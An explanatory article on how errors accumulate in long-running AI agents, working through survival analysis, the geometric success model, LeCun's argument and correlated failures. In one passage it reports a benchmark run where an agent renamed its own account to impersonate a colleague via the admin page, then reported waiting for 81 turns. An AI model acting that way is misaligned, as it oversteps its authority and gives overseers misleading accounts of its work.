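# How errors accumulate in long-running AI agents, and when task success decays geometrically

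## How an agent's own actions return to it as inputs

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task through a series of actions. The model proposes an action, such as a web search or a change to a file. Ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next action. Companies use agents to fix software, research questions on the web and handle customers' bookings. A request may take anywhere from a handful of actions to several hundred, depending on its difficulty.

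In a long task, an agent has to work with whatever it did earlier, so its later actions build on any early mistake. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), which describes a product that uses several Claude models to research a question together, lists among its engineering problems that errors compound because agents carry information from one action to the next. This is an observation from engineering practice, and the article gives no figure for it. Whether an agent that errs once in 100 actions has a realistic chance of completing a task of 200 depends on what happens after an error. Explaining this exactly requires a description of the loop that returns the agent's actions to it as inputs, and a few defined terms.

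### The loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model (the *harness*) assembles a text (the *prompt*) from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a final answer or a request to use a tool. For example, if the user wants an architecture diagram in a project's README file, the model may first request a shell command that prints the file. The harness runs the command, adds the tool request and the printed file to the end of the prompt, and sends the extended prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user.

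Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the model's earlier output remains part of its input as the run continues. Codex also sends the full prompt with every request instead of relying on the server to store earlier ones. At the fortieth action, the model's only information about the first thirty-nine is therefore what the prompt contains and whatever it looks up at that point. The prompt cannot grow indefinitely, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once (its *context window*). When the conversation exceeds a set size, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the whole conversation.

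### Two routes back for a mistake

One way an agent's actions return to it is through the text of its prompt. A wrong conclusion at step 3 is still in the prompt at steps 4, 5 and 6, with nothing to distinguish it from the true statements around it. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of where agents break down, calls the result history error accumulation. Later steps reuse a faulty plan, table or hypothesis as if it were correct, and the output can be internally consistent but still wrong. Shortening the prompt may not prevent this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) notes that a summary can turn "not checked" into "verified".

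The other route is the environment, meaning the files, databases, web pages and accounts that the agent's tools can alter. If the agent writes a mistake into a file and opens the file later, the mistake comes back as an observation. The tool accurately returns the file's contents, but its output may not show that the agent wrote them. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) names both routes and addresses them by saving the agent's context and environment together, at matching moments. Wiping the prompt alone would leave the altered file for the agent to find again, while restoring only the file would leave a prompt that describes a change that no longer exists.

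An agent can discover its mistakes only through the same feedback that spreads them. A failing test or an error message reaches the agent as input, just as a misleading file does. Anthropic found that telling an agent when a tool is failing and letting it adapt works surprisingly well.

An invented example shows both routes. A user asks an agent to raise a payment program's time limit from 30 to 60 seconds. The project contains `client_v2.py`, which the program uses, and `client.py`, which is left over from an older version. The agent lists the files (step 1) and searches them for "timeout" (step 2). At step 3 it misreads `client_v2.py` in the search results as `client.py` and notes that the limit is there. It opens `client.py` (step 4), changes 30 to 60 (step 5), updates the comment above the line (step 6), runs the tests for that file, which pass (step 7), and records in a progress note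 that the new limit is in place (step 8). At step 9 it checks its work by reopening `client.py` and finds a limit of 60 seconds. The prompt now contains the agent's own note that the change is done, and the file matches the note because the agent edited it. Every tool has reported accurately, but the payment program still gives up after 30 seconds.

Wang and colleagues describe a similar real run, in which an agent worked in a simulated software company. It had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent opened the user administration page, renamed its own account to "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and for the remaining 81 turns reported that it was waiting for a reply. *TheAgentCompany* (2024), the benchmark that produced the run, describes what seems to be the same episode, but says the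 agent renamed another user. Wang and colleagues worked from the released log.

### Steps and horizons

A *step* is one decision of the agent, together with the result it reads back. The *step error rate*, p, is the probability that a given step is wrong. This rate depends on the unit being counted. *TheAgentCompany* counts each call to the model as a step, while Bolin counts everything between the user's request and the closing message as one "turn", which may include hundreds of tool calls. A bigger unit has more chances for something to go wrong, so one must convert an error rate per turn before comparing it with an error rate per tool call. The rate also depends on what counts as wrong. In the time-limit example, the agent made one new mistake, at step 3, and then did six sensible things to the wrong file. An annotator who counts only new mistakes finds one error in nine steps, while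 one who counts every step that rests on the mistake finds seven.

The *horizon* of a task, H, is the number of steps it requires. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of research on long tasks, treat it as a property of the task and its surroundings, whichever agent attempts it. They also keep it apart from the amount of text a model can take in, since a harness that summarises as it goes can carry a task of many steps through a small context window. (The "time horizon" familiar from news about AI is something else again: it measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person.)

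A run's *realized* horizon is the number of steps it actually takes, which can differ greatly from the required horizon. Wang and colleagues observe that repeated failures can stretch a task of 20 operations to 80. In *TheAgentCompany*, every model faced the same 175 tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged about 40 steps and completed 11.4% of the tasks, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a newer version of the harness, averaged 27 steps and completed 30.3%. *TheAgentCompany* reports that Flash agents got stuck in loops or wandered aimlessly. It also suggests that GPT-4o, which averaged fewer than 15 steps and completed 8.6%, may have been prone to giving up early. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, but plotting success against the observed length of runs can still mislead, because that length depends partly on how demanding the task is and partly on how badly the run is going.

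### Faults, errors and failures

Wang and colleagues apply to agents a distinction that engineers of dependable computer systems make between faults, errors and failures. A *fault* is a candidate cause, an *error* is a deviation in the system's state, and a *failure* occurs when the system does not deliver what it was supposed to. ("Step error rate" uses "error" more loosely, for any wrong step.) In the example, the misreading at step 3 is the fault. The false note in the prompt and the needless edit in `client.py` are errors, one on each route. The run fails only when the agent reports success while the limit is still 30 seconds. If the agent looked at the search result again at step 10, it could still restore `client.py`, edit the right file and deliver what the user wanted.

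Whether that late repair rescues the run depends on how success is defined. *Strict success* counts a task as done only if no step was wrong. *End-state success* counts it as done if the final state meets the goal, even if some steps were wrong.

Under strict success, the run fails at step 3, regardless of how well the agent performs the next six steps or whether the mistake makes further mistakes more likely. End-state success still depends on whether the agent notices the mistake, can undo the edit, and has enough budget left to redo the work. If a run with no wrong steps always reaches the goal, the strict success rate can't exceed the end-state success rate. The difference between the two rates is the share of runs that reach the goal despite a mistake, either because the agent recovered or because the mistake did no harm.

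Agent tests tend to grade the end state. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The guide says it is often better to grade what the agent produced than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't foresee. *TheAgentCompany* adds partial credit. Half the score is proportional to the checkpoint points earned, and the other half requires full completion, so an agent that earns four-fifths of the points without finishing the task scores 40%. This score measures progress and can't be read as a probability of success.

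The strict standard is still useful because an agent cannot undo every step, and some steps are wrong whatever their outcome. If a colleague had sent the agent in the simulated company the answer it needed, and the server had started, the run would have met its goal with an administrator's account still under a false name. Wang and colleagues therefore define a kind of completion that also requires every action to be within the agent's authority. Strict success is also much the easier of the two standards to calculate, because it depends only on when the first error occurs.

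### Hazard rate and survival curve

Statisticians who study lifetimes and breakdowns use two measures for this. The *hazard rate* at step t, written h(t), is the probability of failing at step t given no failure before it. The *survival curve*, S(t), is the probability of not having failed by the end of step t. A failure is whatever event is being studied; under strict success, it is the first wrong step. The table tracks 1,000 imaginary runs of a five-step task.

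| Step | Runs with no error so far | First error at this step | Hazard rate h(t) | Survival S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 900 | 45 | 0.05 | 0.855 |
| 3 | 855 | 171 | 0.20 | 0.684 |
| 4 | 684 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.684 |
| 5 | 684 | 171 | 0.25 | 0.513 |

Steps 3 and 5 each account for 171 first errors, but step 5 has the higher hazard rate because fewer runs were still error-free by then. No run errs at step 4, so the survival curve, which can never rise, is flat there.

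To get through step t without an error, a run must get through step t − 1 without one and then get step t right. Hence S(t) = S(t − 1) × (1 − h(t)). Since every run starts without an error, S(0) = 1, and applying the rule H times gives

S(H) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(H)).

With the figures in the table, 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 1.00 × 0.75 = 0.513.

This identity does not assume that the steps are independent. Suppose step 5 goes wrong mainly in runs that took some shortcut at step 2. The 0.25 is calculated from all runs that reached step 5 without an error, including those that took the shortcut, so it already accounts for the dependence. Wang and colleagues, who state the identity in the same form, describe such a hazard rate as an average over all the histories that survive to step t. The hazard in a particular run may be well above or below that average.

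When success is judged by the end state, a run can recover from an error, so the share of runs in a correct state can rise as well as fall. A survival curve can never rise, so the identity applies only if the tracked event is an *absorbing error*, one after which the run can no longer succeed. Under strict success, every error is absorbing by definition.

The identity holds for any sequence of hazard rates, so it can't predict anything by itself. The five rates in the table determine how often the five-step task succeeds, but they don't determine the hazard rate at a sixth step. Predicting success on a task of 100 or 1,000 steps requires a rule for how the hazard rate behaves as the run gets longer. The simplest rule is that it stays constant at p, which turns the product for a task of H steps into (1 − p)^H.

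## The geometric model of task success

The usual derivation assumes that every step has the same probability p of being wrong, that the steps are independent, and that the agent never repairs an error. Independence means that the results of earlier steps carry no information about whether the next one will be right.

The first two assumptions make the hazard rate p at every step. Each factor in the product for S(H) is then 1 − p, and a task of H steps succeeds with probability

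(1 − p)^H.

Under strict success, the assumption about repair makes no difference because every error is absorbing anyway. It matters when people use the formula to predict whether the user will get what they asked for. That use also requires the assumption, which few people state, that every wrong step harms the outcome.

This kind of decay is geometric because each extra step multiplies the success rate by the same factor. Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the success rate. An agent that completes 70% of its 50-step tasks should complete 49% of comparable 100-step tasks and 24% of 200-step ones. The model is also memoryless, meaning that a run that has gone 500 steps without a mistake is exactly as likely to err at the next step as a run that has just begun. Both properties can be tested, and neither is obviously true of agents.

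### Lusser's law

Engineers used the same product of probabilities long before language models existed. *A brief history of reliability*, the opening of a textbook by Høyland and Rausand (1994), traces it to Germany in the Second World War. According to its second-hand account, the first ten V-1 missiles all failed, although their builders had taken care to use high-quality parts. Robert Lusser, an engineer brought in as a consultant, worked out that if a system functions only when all its components function, its reliability is the product of theirs.

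Engineers say that such components are in series. The *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 2* defines units as being in series when the whole system fails if any one of them fails before the end of the mission. This is the same as strict success, with "unit" in place of "step". If all N components have the same reliability r, the product of their reliabilities is r^N, and writing r as 1 − p gives the formula for agents. A machine with 1,000 parts, each 99.9% reliable, works about 37% of the time. A series system can be less reliable than its worst part. For example, two components with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 make a system with a reliability of 0.72.

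Høyland and Rausand add that the law is valid only under special assumptions, one of which is independence. Independence is a riskier assumption for an agent's steps than for parts that a manufacturer can test separately, because an agent's later steps start from what earlier steps left behind. Missiles and agents also differ in whether they can be repaired. *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"*, a handbook page from the US standards institute NIST, places the series model among methods for non-repairable components and systems. Nobody can replace a valve on a missile in flight, but an agent can reopen a file and undo its own edit.

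### How quickly success falls

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Since (1 − p)^H equals e^(H × ln(1 − p)), it follows that

(1 − p)^H ≈ e^(−pH).

A run of H steps contains pH wrong steps on average, and to a good approximation the chance of success depends only on that number. It is about 37% when a run averages one wrong step and about 13.5% when it averages two. An agent that errs once in 100 actions has roughly a 13% chance of completing a 200-action task without an error. The approximation is always slightly too high, by a relative error of about p²H/2. For p = 1% and H = 100, it gives 36.8%, compared with an exact figure of 36.6%. For p = 10% and H = 10, it also gives 36.8%, but the exact figure is 34.9%.

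One can also ask how long a task may be if the agent is to succeed with probability s. Setting (1 − p)^H equal to s and taking logarithms gives

H_s = ln(s) / ln(1 − p) ≈ −ln(s) / p.

For s = 50%, this is about 0.69/p. The table gives exact success rates for three task lengths and horizons for three reliability levels, calculated from the formula and rounded.

| Step error rate p | Success at H = 10 | Success at H = 100 | Success at H = 1,000 | Horizon at 50% | Horizon at 80% | Horizon at 99% |
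|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34.9% | 0.003% | effectively 0 | 6.6 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 693 | 223 | 10 |

At p = 1%, the first error occurs at step 100 on average, but half of all runs have made one by about step 69. The average is higher because a minority of runs last much longer without an error.

The ratios between the last three columns are the same at every error rate. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a sixty-ninth of it. So an agent that completes half of its 693-step tasks is 99% reliable only on tasks of 10 steps or fewer. To complete 100-step tasks with 99% reliability, it would need an error rate of about 0.01%. If this model is roughly right, the 50% horizon is a poor guide to which tasks an agent can safely do unsupervised.

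### Tokens, calls and turns

Both the error rate p and the horizon H depend on what counts as a step. Suppose a task takes 200 tool calls and the agent gets 1% of them wrong, so it succeeds 13.4% of the time. If a step is instead a turn of 20 calls, the task has 10 steps. A turn is wrong if any of its calls is wrong, so the error rate is 1 − 0.99^20, or 18.2%, and the predicted success rate is still 0.818^10, or 13.4%. If a step is a token (a word or word fragment) and each call consists of 50 tokens, the same agent has an error rate of 0.02% on a task of 10,000 steps. In general, merging k steps into one changes the error rate from p to 1 − (1 − p)^k and the horizon from H to H/k, but doesn't change the predicted success rate.

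An error rate therefore can't be interpreted without its unit. An agent with a 1% error rate per token has a 50% chance of having made an error after 69 tokens, which is a short paragraph. If the 1% rate is per turn, and each turn has 20 calls, the agent reaches a 50% chance after 69 turns, or almost 1,400 calls.

There is often more than one reasonable unit for counting steps. Wang and colleagues list tool calls, tokens, elapsed time and changes to outside systems among the ways to measure a run, and conclude that no single step count defines a long task. In the simulated company, the agent that renamed its own account took 98 actions over 22 minutes but made only two changes to outside systems. They also mention a simulated vending business in which runs exceed 20 million tokens although the decisions are simple. To have an even chance of getting through 20 million tokens without a fatal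 error, an agent would need an error rate of one in 29 million tokens. The required rate is so low mostly because it is calculated per token, and the task has far fewer decisions than tokens.

Regrouping steps into larger or smaller units is harmless only if the geometric model's assumptions hold. Converting an error rate from one unit to another is accurate only to the extent that errors within the larger unit are independent. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models carry out a fixed number of look-ups and additions in larger or smaller batches per turn. Accuracy changed with batch size, and the effect differed between models. The best unit is probably one that matches a real decision and can be roughly counted before the run begins.

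### Bounds that need no independence

If each of the H steps is wrong in a share p of all runs, the strict success rate lies between max(0, 1 − Hp) and 1 − p, regardless of how errors at different steps depend on one another.

Suppose 1,000 runs of a 100-step task include 1,000 wrong steps, with 10 runs wrong at each step. If every run contains exactly one wrong step, no run succeeds. If the same 10 runs are wrong at every step, the other 990 succeed. If errors are independent, about 366 succeed. A researcher who counted wrong steps would report a 1% error rate in all three cases.

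The lower bound holds because the share of runs with at least one error cannot exceed Hp, the sum of the error rates at each step. The upper bound holds because any run with an error at the first step has already failed. For short tasks with small error rates, the bounds are close enough to be useful. At p = 0.1% and H = 10, success lies between 99% and 99.9%. At p = 1% and H = 50, it lies between 50% and 99%, and independent errors would give 60.5%. Beyond 100 steps at the same error rate, the lower bound is zero, so the error rate alone puts almost no limit on the success rate.

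The p in these bounds differs from the hazard rate because it also counts wrong steps in runs that had already gone wrong. If one mistake makes others more likely, the share of wrong steps in a set of logs will exceed the average hazard rate, and (1 − p)^H will underestimate even the strict success rate. The exact product formula still holds, but its hazard rates have to be measured only on runs with no earlier mistake.

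### LeCun's argument that language models are "doomed"

The best-known use of the formula is an argument against today's language models altogether. Yann LeCun, a machine learning researcher then at Meta and New York University, presented it in March 2023 at a debate on whether language models need sensory grounding, with a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". A model is *autoregressive* if it produces text one token at a time, each chosen in the light of those before it. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, repeated the argument beside a drawing of the tree of all possible token sequences, with a much smaller tree of correct answers inside it. With the unstated premises written out, it runs as follows:

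1. Each token has some probability e of taking the answer outside the tree of correct answers.
2. This probability is the same at every position, and independent of what happened before.
3. An answer that has left the tree cannot return.
4. So an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which approaches zero as n grows.
5. Training can make e smaller but cannot eliminate it.
6. So the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

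LeCun made the point about training in social media posts, which are reproduced on a Japanese web page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always err"). He seems to have been aware of the weakest premise, independence. He called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025). Miranda's *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) distinguishes the algebra, which is valid, from the model of errors, which may not describe any system that people run.

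#### Is the error rate constant?

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that the formula averages over two very different kinds of token. A few *key* tokens depend on distant context or general knowledge, such as a factual claim or a logical connective. Grammar and the surrounding text settle most of the rest, and these become easier to predict as the text goes on. If an answer of n tokens has k key tokens, then

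P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k),

where e_key and e_non are the two error rates. What happens in long answers now depends on how k grows. If it grows with the logarithm of n, success falls as a power of n. If it grows with the square root of n, success falls as a "stretched" exponential, in which the exponent contains the root of n. And if k stops growing because the answer rests on a fixed number of decisions, success stops falling.

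The chance of a correct answer depends heavily on the number of key tokens. Suppose key tokens go wrong 1% of the time and other tokens never do. A 10,000-token answer with 20 key tokens is then correct 82% of the time. With 100 key tokens, the square root of the answer's length, it is correct 37% of the time. If every token were a key token, the answer would almost never be correct.

But there is little evidence that k grows more slowly than n. Arbuzov and colleagues rely chiefly on a measurement by Fang and colleagues, who found that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend markedly on distant context. If that share stays at 9% as n increases, k grows in proportion to n, and success still decays geometrically, but more slowly. With a 1% error rate on key tokens, success falls to 50% at about 770 tokens instead of 69. Arbuzov and colleagues write in one place that the ratio of k to n is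 stable and in another that k grows more slowly than n. Only the second claim would mean that decay is not geometric. They call their work a synthesis and acknowledge that nobody has measured k and both error rates together on one benchmark.

They also overstate two supporting points. First, they attribute a bound of k × e_key on the probability of a disruptive error to the way errors cluster. That is the bound derived above, applied to key tokens, and it holds however the errors are distributed. The improvement comes from counting fewer tokens. Second, they say that a uniform-error model cannot account for the gains from majority voting, where sampling several answers to school mathematics problems and taking the most common one raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points. Such a model can account for them. If each sample is right 40% of the time and the wrong answers scatter over many values,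 the right answer will usually win the vote, even if every sample obeys (1 − e)^n exactly.

A varying error rate may also make success less likely than LeCun's formula predicts. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) examined repetitive tasks with one correct output and found that accuracy falls sharply at a certain length, typically between 10 and 300. Context limits do not explain the drop, since models can read 100,000 tokens or more. A single exponential does not fit it either, and the study proposes a model in which errors at different positions reinforce each other. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that for tasks such as arithmetic, small inaccuracies in the attention mechanism, the part of a model that relates tokens to one another, build up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. Their formula,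 whose two parameters are roughly a noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens, closely matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on a variety of tasks, though not all. These tasks are much narrower than an agent's work on a software project, but the results suggest that when accuracy does not decay exponentially, it may decay faster than an exponential would.

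#### Does every slip matter?

Many token-level slips, such as a clumsy phrase or a different variable name, leave the answer correct. LeCun's definition of e already excludes them, because e is the probability of leaving the set of correct answers. Arbuzov and colleagues emphasize these harmless slips, but this is really an objection to the values people choose for e. Illustrations tend to use 1%, at which a page of text would almost certainly contain a fatal error. In tests by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5, a reasoning model from 2025, could add up as many as 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Under the geometric formula, that corresponds to about one fatal error in 10,000 additions. Each addition probably took several tokens, so the error rate per token would be even lower.

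#### Can a wrong turn be put right?

The most direct criticism targets the premise that an answer can never return to the tree. In the discussion of *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, a LessWrong forum post, the writer Gwern called the argument trivially wrong. A model that reasons in writing before it answers can write a wrong result and then correct it. The probability of a wrong final answer then rises and later falls, which cannot happen if errors only accumulate.

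Another participant replied that this refutes a claim about factual errors but not one about drift. The reply treats human writing as a random process and the model as a slightly different one. As the number of tokens n grows, the probability that the human process would produce the model's text, relative to that of a typical human text, shrinks like e^(−nτ). Here τ is the randomness per token of the model's writing, plus a measure of its divergence from human writing, minus the randomness per token of human writing. The model must then continue texts less and less like those it learned from. In the example that began the discussion, a model commenting on a chess game writes that the queen was captured when it was not, and continues as though it had been.

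The calculation proves less than it seems to. The post's author answered that almost any two different processes diverge in this sense, and that we want each continuation of a text to make sense, even if a human would have been unlikely to write those exact words. The argument also assumes that τ is positive, but a model that always picks the most likely next word can produce text that is more probable under the human process than ordinary human writing is. The worry about the chess game remains, though. A calculation with (1 − e)^n can't determine whether a model copes with its own mistakes, because that depends on what the model learned about such situations in training.

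Miranda proposes using measured success rates to compare LeCun's geometric formula with a two-state model. In the two-state model, the system is either on course or off course, and when it is off course it has some probability of recovering at each step. A program that checks each step, such as the proof checker Lean, makes recovery possible because the system can discard a rejected step and try another. If the two-state model fits the measurements better, the algebra in LeCun's formula is still correct, but the formula does not describe the system being measured. Miranda presents this as a hypothesis and gives no measurements.

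### What the argument still proves

A version of LeCun's argument holds even if the error rate varies and errors depend on one another. Let h(t) be the hazard rate of a fatal error at token t, meaning the probability of a fatal error there given that none has occurred earlier. An error is fatal if it means the final answer will be wrong. By the survival identity, the probability that an n-token output gives a correct answer is the product of the factors 1 − h(t). If every h(t) is at least a fixed ε > 0, this product is at most (1 − ε)^n, so the probability of success falls to zero at least geometrically as n grows.

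The dispute is therefore about whether the hazard of a fatal error has such a floor. Without one, success may fall much more slowly. If the hazard shrinks in proportion to 1/t, success follows a power law, and each doubling of the length reduces it by the same fraction. If the hazard shrinks like 1/t², success can level off above zero. Arbuzov and colleagues' most optimistic case requires a hazard that shrinks in a similar way, because even with a fixed number of key tokens, success decays geometrically if the other tokens retain a small constant risk. At one fatal error per 100,000 ordinary tokens, an answer of 100,000 tokens is correct only 37% of the time.

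Language models could still be reliable at the lengths people care about even if the hazard had a floor. With a hazard of one in a million per token, an answer of 5,000 tokens is correct 99.5% of the time. The probability of success still approaches zero as n goes to infinity, but this is also true for a human author with any fixed risk of an irreparable mistake per word.

The argument also isn't specific to autoregressive models, because the algebra doesn't depend on how the system chooses its tokens. LeCun's proposed replacement would search for a sequence of actions that scores well in an internal model of the world, but it would still carry out those actions one after another. It might do better by rejecting bad plans before acting on them, but that gain would come from a lower rate of fatal errors, and a language model with a good checker could make the same kind of gain. LeCun's design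 might make a larger one, but that claim needs a separate argument.

### Halving the error rate

The participant who defended LeCun's argument on LessWrong said that halving the error rate, "a truly outstanding feat", only doubles the length of text a model can sustain. Sinha and colleagues start from the same doubling but are much more optimistic about it. Their Proposition 1 assumes that step accuracy is constant and independent and that the model doesn't correct itself. The horizon at success rate s is then ln(s)/ln(1 − p), rounded up to a whole step, where p is the error rate per step. (The paper uses p for accuracy instead.) When p is small, the 50% horizon is about 0.69/p, so halving p doubles it.

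Small improvements therefore count for more the better the agent already is. Near a given p, a reduction of Δp in the error rate adds about 0.69 × Δp/p² steps to the horizon. Raising accuracy from 99.0% to 99.1% extends it from 69 steps to 77. An equal gain of a tenth of a percentage point, from 99.8% to 99.9%, extends it from 346 to 693. A sequence of doublings looks like this:

| Step accuracy | Gain in percentage points | Horizon at 50% |
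|---|---|---|
| 99% | – | 69 |
| 99.5% | 0.5 | 138 |
| 99.75% | 0.25 | 277 |
| 99.875% | 0.125 | 554 |

Progress on a test of single steps would appear to be slowing to a halt, even while the length of task the agent can complete grew exponentially. Sinha and colleagues apply this to the finding by the evaluation organisation METR that the 50% horizon of leading models on software tasks had been doubling every seven months. METR measures tasks by human working time, so the comparison assumes that this time is roughly proportional to the number of steps. If the horizon starts at one step, the per-step accuracy needed after t doublings is 2^(−1/2^t), which gives 50%, 71%, 84%, 92% and so on, with each increase smaller than the last.

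The proposition is correct given its assumptions, and it is a good reason not to infer from flattening scores that long tasks will stay out of reach. But it doesn't show that horizons will keep growing. That would require p to keep halving at regular intervals, and shrinking gains in accuracy are equally compatible with an error rate that is levelling off above zero. If accuracy rose from 99% to 99.1%, then to 99.15%, and never passed 99.2%, the horizon would never exceed 86 steps.

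Telling the two cases apart requires measuring very small error rates. Estimating p to within about 10% takes roughly 100 observed errors, or 80,000 steps at an accuracy of 99.875%, and the test's answer key must contain far fewer mistakes than the agent makes. Sinha and colleagues offer the proposition as an illustration, and in their own experiments step accuracy fell as the task went on. The doublings are also less impressive for work that has to be right nearly every time, since the three halvings of the error rate in the table raise the 99% horizon only from one step to eight.

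## Unequal and correlated step errors

The geometric formula, (1 − p)^H, assumes that every step has the same error rate and that errors are independent. Real agents probably violate both assumptions. This can make success more likely than the formula predicts, as a two-step task shows.

Suppose that each step goes wrong in 10% of runs. If the errors are independent, both steps are right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of runs. If the steps always fail together, the same 10% of runs contain both errors, and the other 90% succeed. If they never fail together, 20% of runs contain one error and 80% succeed. One formula covers all three cases:

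P(both right) = (1 − p)² + C.

Here C is the covariance of the two errors, the probability that both steps fail minus p². It equals 0 for independent errors, 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09 for steps that always fail together, and −0.01 for steps that never fail together. Positive correlation raises the strict success rate because the same number of errors is concentrated in fewer runs.

With more than two steps, the covariances between pairs no longer determine whether the success rate is above or below (1 − p)^H. But if no step's hazard rate, meaning its chance of an error given no earlier errors, exceeds the average error rate p, the success rate is at least (1 − p)^H.

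Researchers use the word "correlation" for at least three situations. Error rates may differ between the tasks, runs or models being averaged (*heterogeneity*). One fault may cause errors in several steps or several copies of an agent (a *common-cause error*). The hazard rate may also rise with position, so that a run with no errors so far is more likely to make one at step 80 than at step 8. For a given average step error rate, heterogeneity and common-cause errors make success decay more slowly than the geometric formula predicts. A rising hazard makes it decay faster than an extrapolation from short tasks would predict.

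Differences in error rate between the steps of a single run slightly lower the success rate, while differences between runs raise it. If both steps of a two-step run have a 10% risk of error, 0.9² = 81% of runs succeed. If every run has a 5% risk at one step and a 15% risk at the other, 0.95 × 0.85 = 80.75% succeed. If half of the runs have a 5% risk at both steps and the other half have a 15% risk at both, the success rate is the average of 0.95² and 0.85², or 81.25%. The mean error rate is 10% in all three cases.

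### Averaging over different error rates

Let P be a run's step error rate, which stays fixed within the run but differs between runs. A run with rate P completes H steps with probability (1 − P)^H, so the average success rate is the mean of (1 − P)^H over all runs. For H greater than 1, the function x^H is convex, meaning that its graph curves upward. Jensen's inequality states that the mean of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the mean. Hence

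E[(1 − P)^H] ≥ (1 − E[P])^H,

where E stands for the mean over runs. The two sides are equal only if every run has the same rate.

How much this matters depends on how widely the rates vary. A convenient example is the Beta(1, 99) distribution, whose density is 99(1 − p)^98. Its mean is 1%. The middle 80% of runs have rates between about 0.1% and 2.3%, which seems a plausible spread for a mixture of easy and hard tasks. The average success rate is

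∫ (1 − p)^H × 99(1 − p)^98 dp = 99 / (99 + H),

with the integral running from 0 to 1. The table compares this with a population in which every run has a rate of exactly 1%.

| Steps completed, H | Success if every rate is 1% | Success if rates follow Beta(1, 99) | Pooled hazard at the next step, Beta(1, 99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1.00% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 90.8% | 0.91% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 49.7% | 0.50% |
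| 1,000 | 0.004% | 9.0% | 0.09% |

At 10 steps, the two populations have nearly the same success rate. At 1,000 steps, the mixed population succeeds about 2,000 times as often. Almost all of these successes come from the minority of runs with very low error rates, so a user with a hard task has a much lower chance of success than the 9% average.

The last column shows the hazard rate a researcher would measure by pooling all the runs. It falls from 1% to 0.5% over the first 100 steps because less reliable runs tend to make errors sooner, so the runs still free of errors are increasingly the more reliable ones. No single run becomes more reliable. For example, suppose 500 runs have an error rate of 0.1% per step and another 500 have a rate of 1.9%. After 100 steps, about 452 of the first group and 73 of the second have made no error. The mean error rate of these error-free runs is 0.35%, down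 from 1% for all runs at the start.

Demographers have known for decades that the frailest members of a population die first and leave a hardier group behind. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies this effect to AI. Several analysts had fitted survival curves, including the Weibull curves common in reliability engineering, to agents' success on tasks of different lengths, and concluded that the hazard falls as a task goes on. The paper shows that a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant hazard, can produce exactly the same curves.

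There is good evidence that agents' success rates differ greatly between tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a result from τ-bench, a test of customer service agents. GPT-4o completed 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but only 25% on all eight of eight attempts. If it had the same 61% chance on every task, it would have completed only about 2% (0.61^8) all eight times. Zhao cites a similar figure for METR's tasks. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated attempts at one task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected under independence.

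*Frailty* is the usual name for a hidden difficulty of this kind. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents under Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on assigning tasks to agents, models it as a random multiplier on the hazard rate of every agent that attempts the task. The agents' completion times are independent given the difficulty, but they are correlated for an observer who doesn't know it, because one agent's slow progress suggests that the task is hard. Correlated results therefore don't prove that one error caused another.

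### One fault behind many errors

A common-cause error involves a specific event that someone could find in the logs and often prevent. Wang and colleagues found an example in a public collection of failed agent runs. In 26 of 58 runs of a hand-built team of agents, the model provider's content filter shut down the agent in charge, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The collection's labellers mostly blamed other agents in the team for these failures. Counting the failures as 26 separate mistakes would distort estimates of the agents' error rates, and a more accurate model might have triggered the same filter.

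The fault can also sit inside a single run. Suppose that 5% of runs begin with a false assumption that makes every later step wrong, and that in the other runs each step goes wrong independently with probability 0.1%. The strict success rate is then

S(H) = 0.95 × 0.999^H,

which is 86% at 100 steps. A researcher who counts every wrong step in the logs will find an error rate of about 5.1%. Putting that rate into the geometric formula gives a success rate of 0.5%. The formula fails so badly here because it spreads the errors of a few ruined runs over all the others.

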